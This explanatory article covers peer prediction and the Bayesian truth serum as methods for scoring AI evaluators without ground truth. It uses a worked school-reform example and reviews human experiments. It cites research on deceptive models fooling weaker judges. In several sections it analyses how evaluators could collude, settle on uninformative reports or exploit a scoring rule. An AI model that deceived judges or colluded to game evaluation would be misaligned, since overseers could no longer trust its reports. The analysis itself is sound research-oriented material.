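# Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum for AI evaluators

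## Scoring a judgment when the truth never arrives

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody will ever learn. These methods put the same question to several people or machines and reward each according to how its answer compares with the others' answers. The Bayesian truth serum, a closely related method that Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, also asks each respondent to predict what the others will say. Economists and computer scientists devised these methods for surveys, reviews, peer grading and image labelling. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them. Language models have since become respondents too, because developers increasingly use them to grade other models' work.

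Suppose a ministry reformed its schools twenty years ago and wants to know whether the reform left people better off. It gives several AI evaluators the same budgets, test results, interviews and follow-up studies. Each evaluator returns a verdict, High if it judges that the reform did good and Low if it judges that it did not. The ministry would like to pay for good verdicts, or to use the payments as a training signal, so it needs a way to score them.

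Measurement can partly help in such cases. *Comprehensive School Reform and Labor Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Ollikainen, 2021) studied the Finnish reform of 1972–1977, which raised the age at which schools separated pupils into vocational and academic tracks from 11 to 16. Municipalities adopted the reform in different years, so Ollikainen could compare pupils of the same age who did and did not go through it, using population registers that covered about 492,000 people and nearly three decades of working life. The reform lowered employment early in people's careers and raised it from the mid-30s onward. A study that stopped at age 30 would have concluded that the reform reduced employment. The earnings results depended on the statistical model, although a gain did appear late in the career.

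Those data are excellent by the standards of the field, but they cover only jobs and wages. Education aims to improve lifetime well-being, as the economist Lavy points out in an account of a school-choice experiment in Tel Aviv two decades on, whereas researchers measure things like college entry, completed years of schooling, earnings and crime. Lehmann raises another problem, which applies to policy advice in general. A government almost never gets evidence on the consequences of the decision it did not take. However long the ministry tracks its former pupils, it can't observe how they would have fared under the old schools.

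### Why forecast scoring does not help

For questions that do resolve, proper scoring rules have been a good solution since the 1950s. They give forecasters the highest expected score for stating the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that forecasters could not game by being dishonest.

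The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an average score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 by their own estimate. Exaggerating to 0.95 gives −0.64, and hedging at 0.5 gives −0.69. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below one is negative; adding a constant can make them positive without changing the best report. Waghmare and Ziegel use the opposite sign and treat the score as a penalty. The score doesn't depend on what other forecasters do, so Lehmann advises using proper scoring rather than mechanisms that compare reports with one another wherever the truth is available.

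AI systems do well under such rules. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. But both contests use questions that resolve, and a new entrant on ForecastBench waits about 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard. The logarithmic rule cannot score a forecast until the outcome is known.

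Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even when a report only might be checked, because a small chance of a check scales down the expected payment without changing which report is best. Spot checks rely on this by verifying a small random share of reports against the truth, at some cost. No such check is available for the twenty-year question about the reform.

### Asking another model

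When there is no answer key, the usual substitute is LLM-as-a-judge, in which another language model reads a piece of work and judges its quality directly, and that verdict becomes the score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the main forms, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or grades a single one. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic version as a function from the work and any context supplied with it to a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter training data and as rewards in training.

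Problems start when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe an extreme case in which a judge's own answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the key, and every model tested gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers counts as a mistake, so the ranking is exactly reversed. Evaluators can correct a biased judge with a sample of true answers. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half compared with an evaluation without a judge, and the ministry has fewer than half.

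Deliberate deception makes judging harder. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A second opinion can help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker judges ruled on stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. When judges heard only a defence from the model that wrote the solution, they were more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. An independent critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, cutting the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Those were the pairings in which the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and in which the judge checked the critic's claims. A program could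 verify the solutions to all the problems, so it is unclear whether the result applies to a question like the ministry's.

A stronger judge is only a partial remedy, because some errors cannot be detected from the work alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares three judges of increasing capability that look for factual errors in answers based on a source document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges hardly differed within each condition. No document records the outcome of the school reform, so every judge has to work without one.

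### A running example

Peer prediction scores judgments without a better-informed judge to check them. It requires several evaluators to assess the same item, and their conclusions must be related in some regular way.

In a small model of this problem, the reform is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. Each evaluator privately reaches a conclusion, High or Low, called its *signal*. The correct signal is High if the reform was good and Low if it was bad, and each evaluator gets the correct one with probability 0.7. The evaluator then gives the mechanism a *report*, which may differ from its signal. The mechanism scores that report using the report of another evaluator, called a *peer*. The signals are independent given the truth, so once the truth is fixed, one evaluator's mistake doesn't change the probability that another makes one.

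An evaluator sees High with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Two evaluators both see High with probability 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.41. The remaining probabilities follow from the same calculation.

| | Peer sees High | Peer sees Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sees High | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Evaluator sees Low | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Most of the theory relies on a *common prior*, the assumption that all the evaluators know these numbers and reason from the same probabilities over the truth and over each other's signals. Qiu and colleagues regard this assumption as the biggest obstacle to practical use, since models trained on different data need not have the same prior.

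An evaluator's signal is only one input to its opinion, so the two can differ. An evaluator that sees Low lowers its probability that the reform was good from 0.8 to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so it still thinks the reform was more likely good than bad. The ministry still wants the signals because it can combine many of them. With enough independent evaluators, about 70 percent of the signals will be High if the reform was good and about 30 percent if it was bad, so the ministry can tell which it was from the share of High signals.

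### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, scores an evaluator 1 if its report matches its peer's and 0 if it does not. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game that had pairs of strangers label images.

An evaluator that has seen Low, and expects its peer to report honestly, expects the peer to report High with probability 0.21/0.38, about 0.55, and Low with probability 0.45. It therefore earns 0.55 on average by lying and reporting High, but only 0.45 by reporting Low. An evaluator that has seen High does better by telling the truth, since its peer agrees with probability 0.41/0.62, about 0.66. Evaluators that follow these incentives always report High, so the ministry loses the evidence that the reform may have failed.

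Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, state the general condition. Paying for agreement supports honesty only if each signal makes the same signal the most likely one for the peer: Pr[High | High] must exceed Pr[Low | High], and Pr[Low | Low] must exceed Pr[High | Low]. The example fails the second requirement. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, both requirements hold only when the prior probability of a good reform lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, a signal that contradicts the prior is too weak to overturn it, and whoever receives it does better to guess with the majority. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the partner will, does best to type "lynx", because specialist knowledge is rewarded only when the partner is likely to have it too.

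An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. It is *truthful* if every evaluator reports its signal and *uninformative* if reports do not depend on signals. Under this payment, honest reporting is not an equilibrium, but all evaluators always saying High is an uninformative equilibrium. When all say High, each evaluator is paid 1 every time, compared with an average of 0.41 + 0.17 = 0.58 if everyone were honest.

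Agreement, then, is a poor measure of how much one report tells about another. *Mutual information* is a better one. It compares how often each pair of reports occurs with how often the pair would occur if the two reports were unrelated:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when the reports are independent. Two evaluators that always say High agree perfectly but have zero mutual information, because one's report gives no information about the other's. For honest reports in the example, the value is only about 0.0059, because two signals that are each right 70 percent of the time are weakly correlated. If one evaluator changes half of its Lows to High at random, the value falls to about 0.0022.

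That fall is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem that altering a signal without new information cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, used the theorem to design mechanisms that reward evaluators according to the mutual information between their reports, so that distorting a signal cannot earn more than reporting it truthfully. However, an evaluator that always says Low for High and High for Low loses no information, so it earns the same reward as a truthful one.

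### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that a mechanism "rewards honesty" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for the others.

Honesty is an equilibrium if no evaluator can expect a higher score by misreporting its signal when all the others report theirs honestly. We can check this by calculation, as we did above for output agreement, which failed. Kong and Schoenebeck call a mechanism truthful if it passes.

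A mechanism can have several equilibria, so showing that truthful reporting is one of them doesn't show that evaluators will reach it. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore also ask whether the truthful equilibrium pays more than the others. A truthful equilibrium may also not survive small disturbances, as Frongillo and colleagues show for graders whose impression of an essay is a number and who report High when it exceeds a threshold. In their example, the impression is the sum of a component shared by all graders and a component private to each, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the threshold at 0, output agreement supports honest reporting. With the threshold at 0.1, a grader with an impression of 0.11 sees only a 0.48 probability that a peer's impression exceeds the threshold, and so reports Low. As borderline graders do this, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13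 and then to 0.16, until everyone reports Low for every essay. This instability matters more for models than for people filling in a survey once, because training on a payment moves a model in many small steps toward whatever earns more.

Honest reports may not be about the outcome that matters. In the running example they are, by assumption, because only the truth about the reform connects the signals. Real evaluators may have other things in common. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who all base their reports on the first word of the essay. AI evaluators might also respond to a shared cue, such as how long or how well written the ministry's files are. Each would faithfully report what it had concluded, and none would gain by deviating. The mutual information between their reports could be far higher than 0.0059 even if none of it concerned the pupils.

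## The original peer-prediction method and its uninformative equilibria

Output agreement fails in the running example because an evaluator that has seen Low still expects its peer to report High. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; final version 2005) describes the same problem in online reviews, where a buyer rewarded for matching the next rating does better to hide a bad experience with a highly rated seller. Its solution, the peer-prediction method, turns each report into a prediction of the peer's report and pays according to how accurate that prediction is.

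### How the payment works

The ministry must know the prior probability that the reform was good, 0.8, and the accuracy of the signals, 0.7. Each evaluator reports only High or Low. The ministry then works out how likely an evaluator with that signal would think it that its peer reports High: 0.661 after High and 0.553 after Low, as calculated earlier. Finally, the ministry applies a proper scoring rule to this prediction, using the peer's actual report as the outcome. The logarithmic rule gives four possible payments:

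| | Peer reports High | Peer reports Low |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports High | −0.414 | −1.083 |
| Evaluator reports Low | −0.593 | −0.804 |

Suppose an evaluator has seen Low and its peer is honest. Its expected scores are:

$$\text{report Low: } 0.5526\times(-0.5931)+0.4474\times(-0.8044)\approx-0.688$$

$$\text{report High: } 0.5526\times(-0.4136)+0.4474\times(-1.0826)\approx-0.713$$

An honest report scores higher, even though the peer is still more likely to say High. After seeing High, an honest report scores −0.640 and a lie scores −0.665. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

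The general proof is that an honest report leads the ministry to the evaluator's own belief about the peer, which is the prediction that a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score, while a false report leads it to a different prediction. The evaluator doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it trusts the ministry's calculations and expects its peer to be honest.

The proof requires different signals to lead to different beliefs about the peer, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that some version of this condition is necessary. If two signals leave an evaluator with identical beliefs about everyone else's signals, any report that pays best after one also pays best after the other, so no payment based on reports alone can give the evaluator a strict incentive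 to report the two signals differently.

In the example, reporting High pays more if and only if the evaluator believes that its peer will report High with probability above 0.608. An honest evaluator's belief is above this threshold after seeing High (0.661) and below it after seeing Low (0.553). But an evaluator that starts from a 0.9 probability that the reform was good still expects its peer to report High with probability 0.618 after seeing Low, so it does better by falsely reporting High. With the ministry's payments fixed, honesty is best only for evaluators whose prior is between about 0.59 and 0.89.

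Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters for their prior beliefs as well, preferably before they see the item. They find it harder to handle a rater who has separate information about what the peer will think. An economist on a review panel, for example, may have some idea how the computer scientists will receive a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, she may distort it to improve the prediction of their views that the panel derives from it. An AI evaluator that had learned how other models tend to judge would have the same incentive.

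The payments must also make it worthwhile to read the files. An evaluator that skips them does best to report High, and its expected payment is then −0.668 if its peer is honest. Reading them and reporting honestly raises this to −0.658, a gain of less than 0.01. The ministry can multiply all the payments by a constant without affecting the incentive to be honest. If reading costs $10, the multiplier has to exceed about 1,040, and the highest and lowest payments would then differ by almost $700.

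### Why everyone can say High

The proof assumed an honest peer. If the peer instead always reports High, only the first column of the payment table matters. An evaluator then earns −0.414 for reporting High and −0.593 for reporting Low, whatever they have seen. Everyone always reporting High is therefore an uninformative equilibrium. It pays each evaluator −0.414 every time, while honest evaluators average 0.62 × (−0.640) + 0.38 × (−0.688), or about −0.66, and have to do the reading. Always reporting Low is also an equilibrium, but it pays −0.804, which is less than honesty pays.

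A different scoring rule would not remove the problem. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, first published in 2009, Jurca and Faltings (2014) explain why any payment that compares a yes-or-no report with a single peer's report has this problem. For honesty to be an equilibrium, reporting High must pay more than reporting Low when the peer says High, and less when the peer says Low. These same conditions make "always High" and "always Low" equilibria. They also mean that the largest of the four payments goes to a pair of evaluators that agree. Honest evaluators sometimes disagree, so they earn an average of all four payments, while evaluators that always give the best-paid report earn the maximum every time.

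Jurca and Faltings illustrate this with customers who rate a plumber. A customer whose rating matches another customer's earns $1.54 if the rating is positive and $2.62 if it is negative; otherwise she earns nothing. These payments make honesty worth $1 more than lying after either experience, and an honest customer earns about $1.41 on average. But if all customers always praise the plumber, each earns $1.54, and if they all always complain, each earns $2.62.

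In other equilibria, evaluators randomise. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show that peer prediction with two signals always has between seven and nine equilibria. By their formula, the running example has seven. In one of them, evaluators report every High honestly but also report about 12 percent of their Lows as High.

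That equilibrium is a tipping point. An evaluator that sees Low should still report it if its peers change fewer than 12 percent of their Lows to High. If they change more, it should report High, and as others reach the same conclusion the whole group moves to "always High". Similarly, an evaluator that sees High does better to report Low once its peers change more than about 8 percent of their Highs to Low. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but it stops being the best response when others misreport more than a small amount.

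Miller and colleagues recognised that raters might collude. Their safeguards include choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and taking each rater's payment out of another's, which is possible with three or more raters and makes the payments sum to zero. The raters' total payment is then the same if they all say High, but they still avoid the work of forming an opinion.

### Paying for agreement with all but one

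Honest evaluators rarely agree completely, and Jurca and Faltings use this to discourage evaluators from all giving the same report. Their method compares each report with several others and pays most when all but one of the others agree with it.

With four evaluators in the running example, each has three peers. An evaluator that reports High earns 1 if exactly two peers also report High, and one that reports Low earns 1.5 if exactly two peers also report Low. If its peers are honest, an evaluator that sees Low has an expected payment of 0.42 for reporting Low and 0.35 for reporting High. One that sees High has an expected payment of 0.42 for reporting High and 0.32 for reporting Low. If everyone reports High, nobody earns anything. Jurca and Faltings add a tiny payment for a lone dissenter, so that "always High" is no longer an equilibrium.

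The method needs at least four evaluators, so that each has three peers. It must reward a High when the peers report more Highs than they do when it rewards a Low, and the peers cannot be unanimous in either case. Two peers can disagree in only one way, with one High and one Low, so they cannot provide both cases. Saving money also makes collusion easier. Jurca and Faltings prove that the cheapest payments that support honesty reward evaluators only when all their reports agree.

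The rule with four evaluators is still vulnerable to collusion. Suppose three of them always report High and the fourth always reports Low. Each of the three has two peers that agree with it and earns 1. The fourth earns only the tiny payment for dissent, but would earn nothing by switching to High. No evaluator gains by changing its report alone, and together they earn about 3, compared with 1.68 if all were honest. They would have to agree on which one dissents, and might have to compensate it.

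Jurca and Faltings therefore distinguish forms of collusion by how many participants collude, whether they can use different strategies and whether they can share their earnings. If everyone can collude, use different strategies and share the money, no payment scheme can enforce honesty, because the group will choose whichever reports earn the most in total. A person who controls several online accounts can collude this way without transferring money, and so could a developer that supplied all four evaluators. The positive results for weaker forms of collusion assume a known common prior and consider only deterministic strategies, on the grounds that people are unlikely to use complicated mixtures.

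### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues keep the bad equilibria but try to give evaluators a higher score for honesty than they would get in any of them, including those in which evaluators randomize. They call an equilibrium with the highest score focal. In the running example, the logarithmic rule doesn't make honesty focal even if we ignore the unanimous equilibria, because evaluators score −0.636 in the equilibrium where they change 12 percent of their Lows, which is higher than their score for honesty.

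They first choose the scoring rule to fit the prior, so that honest reporting pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals. For some priors the payments are simple: 0 for disagreement, 1 for agreement on one of the two answers, and a smaller amount for agreement on the other. They then deal with the "always High" and "always Low" equilibria by fining an evaluator whenever all the *other* evaluators give the same report. The evaluator can't affect this fine by changing its own report, so its incentives stay the same, but evaluators are paid less when they all give the same report.

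Honest evaluators will sometimes incur the fine too. With four evaluators in the running example, an honest evaluator's three peers all report High 28 percent of the time. With 20 evaluators, the other 19 do so less than 0.1 percent of the time, so a fine large enough to deter unanimity costs honest evaluators almost nothing. Kong and colleagues calculate that no more than 30 participants are needed in an example with a fairly unfavourable prior. They also note that honesty cannot be made focal with only two participants.

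Their method still needs a known prior, and it covers only questions with two answers. The signals must be positively correlated, and one signal must be more common than the other. Without that last condition, evaluators could swap the two labels and their reports would look statistically the same as honest ones.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, drop the requirement that the designer know the prior. They show that for any mechanism without this requirement, and any way of relabelling the signals, there is a setting in which relabelled reports earn at least as high a reward as honest ones. A designer can therefore at best make honesty tie with relabelling and beat everything else.

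Their Disagreement Mechanism achieves this among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. It also asks each participant to predict the others' reports. Each participant earns more by agreeing with others, but the group's total payment rises with disagreement between participants who have different signals. Colluders use what they know about one another's strategies to agree more, which reduces the group's total. The proof relies on information monotonicity, the principle behind the data-processing inequality.

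This mechanism handles any finite number of possible answers, but participants must still share a common prior. Honesty is strictly better than blurring the signals only if each signal provides different evidence about what others have seen. If participants use different strategies, the guarantee is only approximate and requires a large group.

### What agreement can reveal without these assumptions

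Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that no mechanism can give strict incentives for truthful reports in every setting unless its designer knows how the participants' information is related or assumes limits on what that information can be like. Even with such assumptions, almost all mechanisms have equilibria from which the designer learns nothing.

Output agreement makes no assumptions of this kind, yet von Ahn and Dabbish's image-labelling game used it to collect useful labels for over 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen's explanation is that rewarding agreement elicits the correct answer according to *common knowledge*, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

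Suppose the school reform could have succeeded, failed by lowering wages, or failed by harming pupils' well-being. The first evaluator can tell only whether it failed, the second can also tell how, and both know this about each other. Whether the reform failed is then common knowledge between them, so a payment for agreement can elicit it. The payment cannot elicit how the reform failed, because the first evaluator has no way to match the second's answer.

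In the running example the signals are noisy and private, so the evaluators share only the prior, under which the reform was probably good. When output agreement leads everyone to say High, their answer is correct given their common knowledge, but the ministry learns nothing new. Output agreement works much better for labelling a picture of a dog, where most people can see the answer and expect others to see it too.

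### Tests on people

Theory alone doesn't show which equilibrium people will choose. Miller and colleagues expected honesty to be the natural choice, because raters have little chance to communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this through an online experiment with 1,988 people and 861 games.

Players imagined children collecting sweets at Halloween. A house was equally likely to be of type A, where 20 percent of the sweets were M&M's, or type B, where 70 percent were; the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet from the same house and told a clown that it was an M&M or a gummy bear. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind. Groups of three or four repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each player received $1 for taking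 part and a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

The experiment compared four versions of Jurca and Faltings's method. Payments depended on one randomly chosen peer in the first two versions and on all three peers in the others.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all say the same | Games ending in the main uninformative equilibrium | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
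| One peer, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46%, all M&M's | about 5% |
| One peer, both pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all gummy bears | under 4% |
| Three peers, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, a three-to-one split | 0% |
| Three peers, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2%, all M&M's | 0% |

In the second version, neither kind of sweet paid more, but gummy bears were slightly more common, and players used this to coordinate, as several said in the exit survey. The last two versions prevented most players from settling on the same answer but didn't make them honest. Only 20 percent of players in the third version and 16 percent in the fourth told the truth throughout. In the fourth, players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they could have expected if all had been honest.

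A separate group of 411 people received a fixed $0.90 per round whatever they said. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with about 15 percent under the first peer-prediction rule. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth is no harder than acting strategically. They suggest that truth-telling was the easiest option for people on fixed pay, while seeing the payment tables led the others to look for a better strategy.

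The comparison has limits. The people on fixed pay played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so more than the payment differed between the groups. Kong and colleagues point out that the players saw the payments but nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have reason to tell them. Lehmann adds that telling the truth took no effort, since players only had to name the sweet they received. Fixed pay would probably work less well if people had to research a difficult question first. He also notes that playing many rounds with the same group made coordination easy, and that a designer could avoid this in practice. Training AI evaluators on such payments would also involve many rounds.

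Later evidence does little to settle the matter. Lehmann examines a 2020 study by Mandal and colleagues, which tried to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting. In every group, participants' forecasts were worse on average than random guesses. The study also compared these forecasts with average forecasts from an earlier tournament, which had paid its forecasters for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The study's participants were therefore compared with peers who already had a reason to be honest and could not collude with them, so the study could not show whether people paid only by comparison with one another would tell the truth.

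## The Bayesian truth serum

The original peer-prediction method works only if the ministry knows the evaluators' common prior. The Bayesian truth serum instead gets the information it needs from the evaluators, by asking each one to report High or Low and to predict what share of the others will report High. An answer scores well if it is more common than the evaluators predicted.

### How the score works

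The *information score* depends on the answer. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of evaluators that give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of all their predictions of that share, everyone who gave answer $k$ earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

The *prediction score* rewards accurate predictions. An evaluator that predicted the shares $p_k$ earns

$$\alpha\sum_k \bar{x}_k\ln\frac{p_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

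The prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule with the group's answers as the outcome. A perfect prediction earns 0 and any other earns less. The weight of this score is set by $\alpha$. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) note in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* that honesty is an equilibrium for any positive $\alpha$.

The information score favours honesty because people tend to expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, imagine a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Those who have exaggerated think it more common than the others do, so they expect the average prediction, which includes the others' lower guesses, to be too low. Those who have never exaggerated likewise expect the average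 prediction for "no" to be too low. A Bayesian should learn something from their own opinion because it is a sample of one, though psychologists once treated this habit of generalising from oneself as a bias.

In the running example, an evaluator that sees Low expects 44.7 percent of the others to see Low. It also expects evaluators that see High to predict only 33.9 percent. The average prediction will fall between these figures, so the evaluator expects Low to be more common than predicted, even though it expects to be in the minority.

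With a large and honest group, the scores depend on whether the reform was good:

| | Reform was good | Reform was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting High | 70% | 30% |
| Average prediction for High | 62.7% | 58.3% |
| Information score for High | 0.111 | −0.665 |
| Information score for Low | −0.205 | 0.531 |

An evaluator that has seen Low gives a good reform a probability of 0.632. Its expected information scores are:

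$$\text{report Low: } 0.632\times(-0.205)+0.368\times 0.531\approx 0.066$$

$$\text{report High: } 0.632\times 0.111+0.368\times(-0.665)\approx -0.175$$

After seeing High, its expected score is 0.036 for reporting High and −0.134 for reporting Low. Honest reporting has the higher expected score in both cases, and the ministry did not need to know the 0.8 or the 0.7.

Bayes' rule shows why this holds in general. If everyone else is honest and the signals are independent given the truth, the information score for answer $k$ in a large group equals

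$$\sum_j \bar{x}_j\left[\ln \Pr(\text{truth}\mid j,k)-\ln \Pr(\text{truth}\mid j)\right]$$

This is the average amount by which adding $k$ to another evaluator's signal $j$ would raise the log probability of the truth. The evaluator's report affects only the first term, which is a logarithmic score for a forecast based on two signals. The expected score is highest when $k$ is the evaluator's actual signal. The ministry can therefore pay for information about the truth without learning the truth. But "truth" in this formula means whatever makes the signals agree, which could be a shared cue such as the length of the files.

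### What colluders can gain

If $\alpha$ is 1, the two parts of the score cancel across the group. The average information score is $\sum_k \bar{x}_k\ln(\bar{x}_k/\bar{y}_k)$, and the average prediction score is its negative. Suppose all the evaluators say High and predict that everyone else will. High is then as common as predicted, so each evaluator scores ln 1 = 0 for its answer and 0 for its prediction. Honest evaluators also average 0, so colluding gains them nothing except not having to read the files. Under the peer-prediction payments, the same collusion raised the average from −0.66 to −0.41.

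Setting $\alpha$, the weight on predictions, below 1 would let the group earn a positive total score by colluding. Suppose everyone says High but predicts that only 50 percent will. Each information score is then ln 2, or 0.69. With $\alpha$ at 1, the penalty for the bad predictions is also 0.69, so each evaluator's total is zero. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the penalty is half as large, and each evaluator keeps 0.35. Any evaluator could score higher by secretly predicting 100 percent, so the group would have to enforce the agreement.

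Even when the scores sum to zero, some evaluators can gain at the expense of others. Suppose a fifth of a large group agrees to report Low without reading anything and to predict, using the prior, that 49.6 percent will report High. The rest are honest and don't know about the plan, so their predictions don't allow for the extra Low reports. Low is then surprisingly common whether the reform was good or bad. The colluders gain about 0.17 each on average, and the honest evaluators lose about 0.04 each. Models from one developer that shared an unexpected leaning toward Low would have much the same advantage without colluding.

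Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty is not the only equilibrium. Lehmann adds that some of the others pay at least as much.

### Smaller groups and different priors

The proof assumes that the group is large enough for one evaluator to have almost no effect on the averages. It also assumes a common prior, so that everyone with the same signal makes the same prediction. Lehmann points out that this is easy to check because respondents state their predictions, but he found no study that reported checking it. In published data from related studies, people often started from very different priors.

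Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, describe their Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which needs only three respondents but allows only two answers. It takes one peer's prediction, moves it up if the evaluator reports High or down by the same amount if it reports Low, and scores the result against a third evaluator's report. In the running example, the peer predicts High with probability 0.661 if it saw High and 0.553 if it saw Low. If the evaluator saw Low, someone who knew both signals would lower those predictions to 0.620 and 0.469, so the evaluator expects a better score from reporting Low. If it saw High, they would rise to 0.682 and 0.620, so it expects a better score from reporting High. This holds because the method uses a quadratic scoring rule, under which moving a prediction toward the evaluator's belief always has a higher expected score than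 moving it the same distance away.

The robust version still requires a common prior. To remove that requirement, Witkowski and Parkes ask each participant for one prediction before seeing the evidence and another afterwards. The direction of the change reveals the participant's signal, whatever its prior. For instance, an evaluator that gives a good reform a prior probability of 0.9 would earn more by lying under the original peer-prediction payments. Here it would first predict High with probability 0.66 and then, after seeing Low, with probability 0.62. The fall shows that it saw Low. In a simpler version, participants report High or Low instead of making the second prediction, but the designer must then know a minimum amount by which signals change beliefs. Both versions work only for questions with two answers.

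The ministry could easily ask a model for a prediction before giving it the files. But if the model had read about the reform in training, that prediction would already reflect some of the evidence. The change in its prediction after reading the files would show only what the files added.

### Tests on people

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so any claim to recognise one of those was false. The scoring formula did not use information about which items were made up. Some participants also received 10 cents (in the first experiment) or 25 cents (in the second) for every item they said they recognised, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

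| Share of invented items "recognised" | No serum | No serum, paid to exaggerate | Serum | Serum, paid to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 133 people | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, 117 people | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The serum had little effect on recognition of real items among people who had no reason to exaggerate. The scores also favoured honest answers in the serum groups. In the first experiment's plain serum group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored −0.99 on average, and denying it scored 0.34. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the group paid only to exaggerate, claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23 and denying it 0.08. The formula rewarded the false claim because more people made it than the group had predicted.

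In the second experiment, the serum did little to reduce false claims about three of the invented items: the grammatical term "interjunction" and the films *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* and *School for Dogs*. Between 36 and 54 percent of the serum group claimed to recognise them, about as many as in the control group. Weaver and Prelec think many people honestly confused them with similar real terms and films, a kind of mistake that better incentives for honesty do not correct.

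It is less clear that the formula itself made people honest. In most tests, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them more but did not explain the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that it would work just as well if the researchers never calculated a score. The promise can also be false, since honesty maximises a person's expected score only if the others are honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. Lehmann cites one study in which honesty did not maximise expected scores.

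Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closest to testing the formula. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, and showed them the payments after each item. Claims to recognise invented items became less common as the survey went on. In the last quarter of the survey, these claims were rarer than in the second experiment's control group, although not significantly rarer than in its serum group. But the researchers had fixed the payments in advance, using scores from the second experiment. Participants could learn which answers paid, but they could not affect one another's scores or settle together on a different equilibrium.

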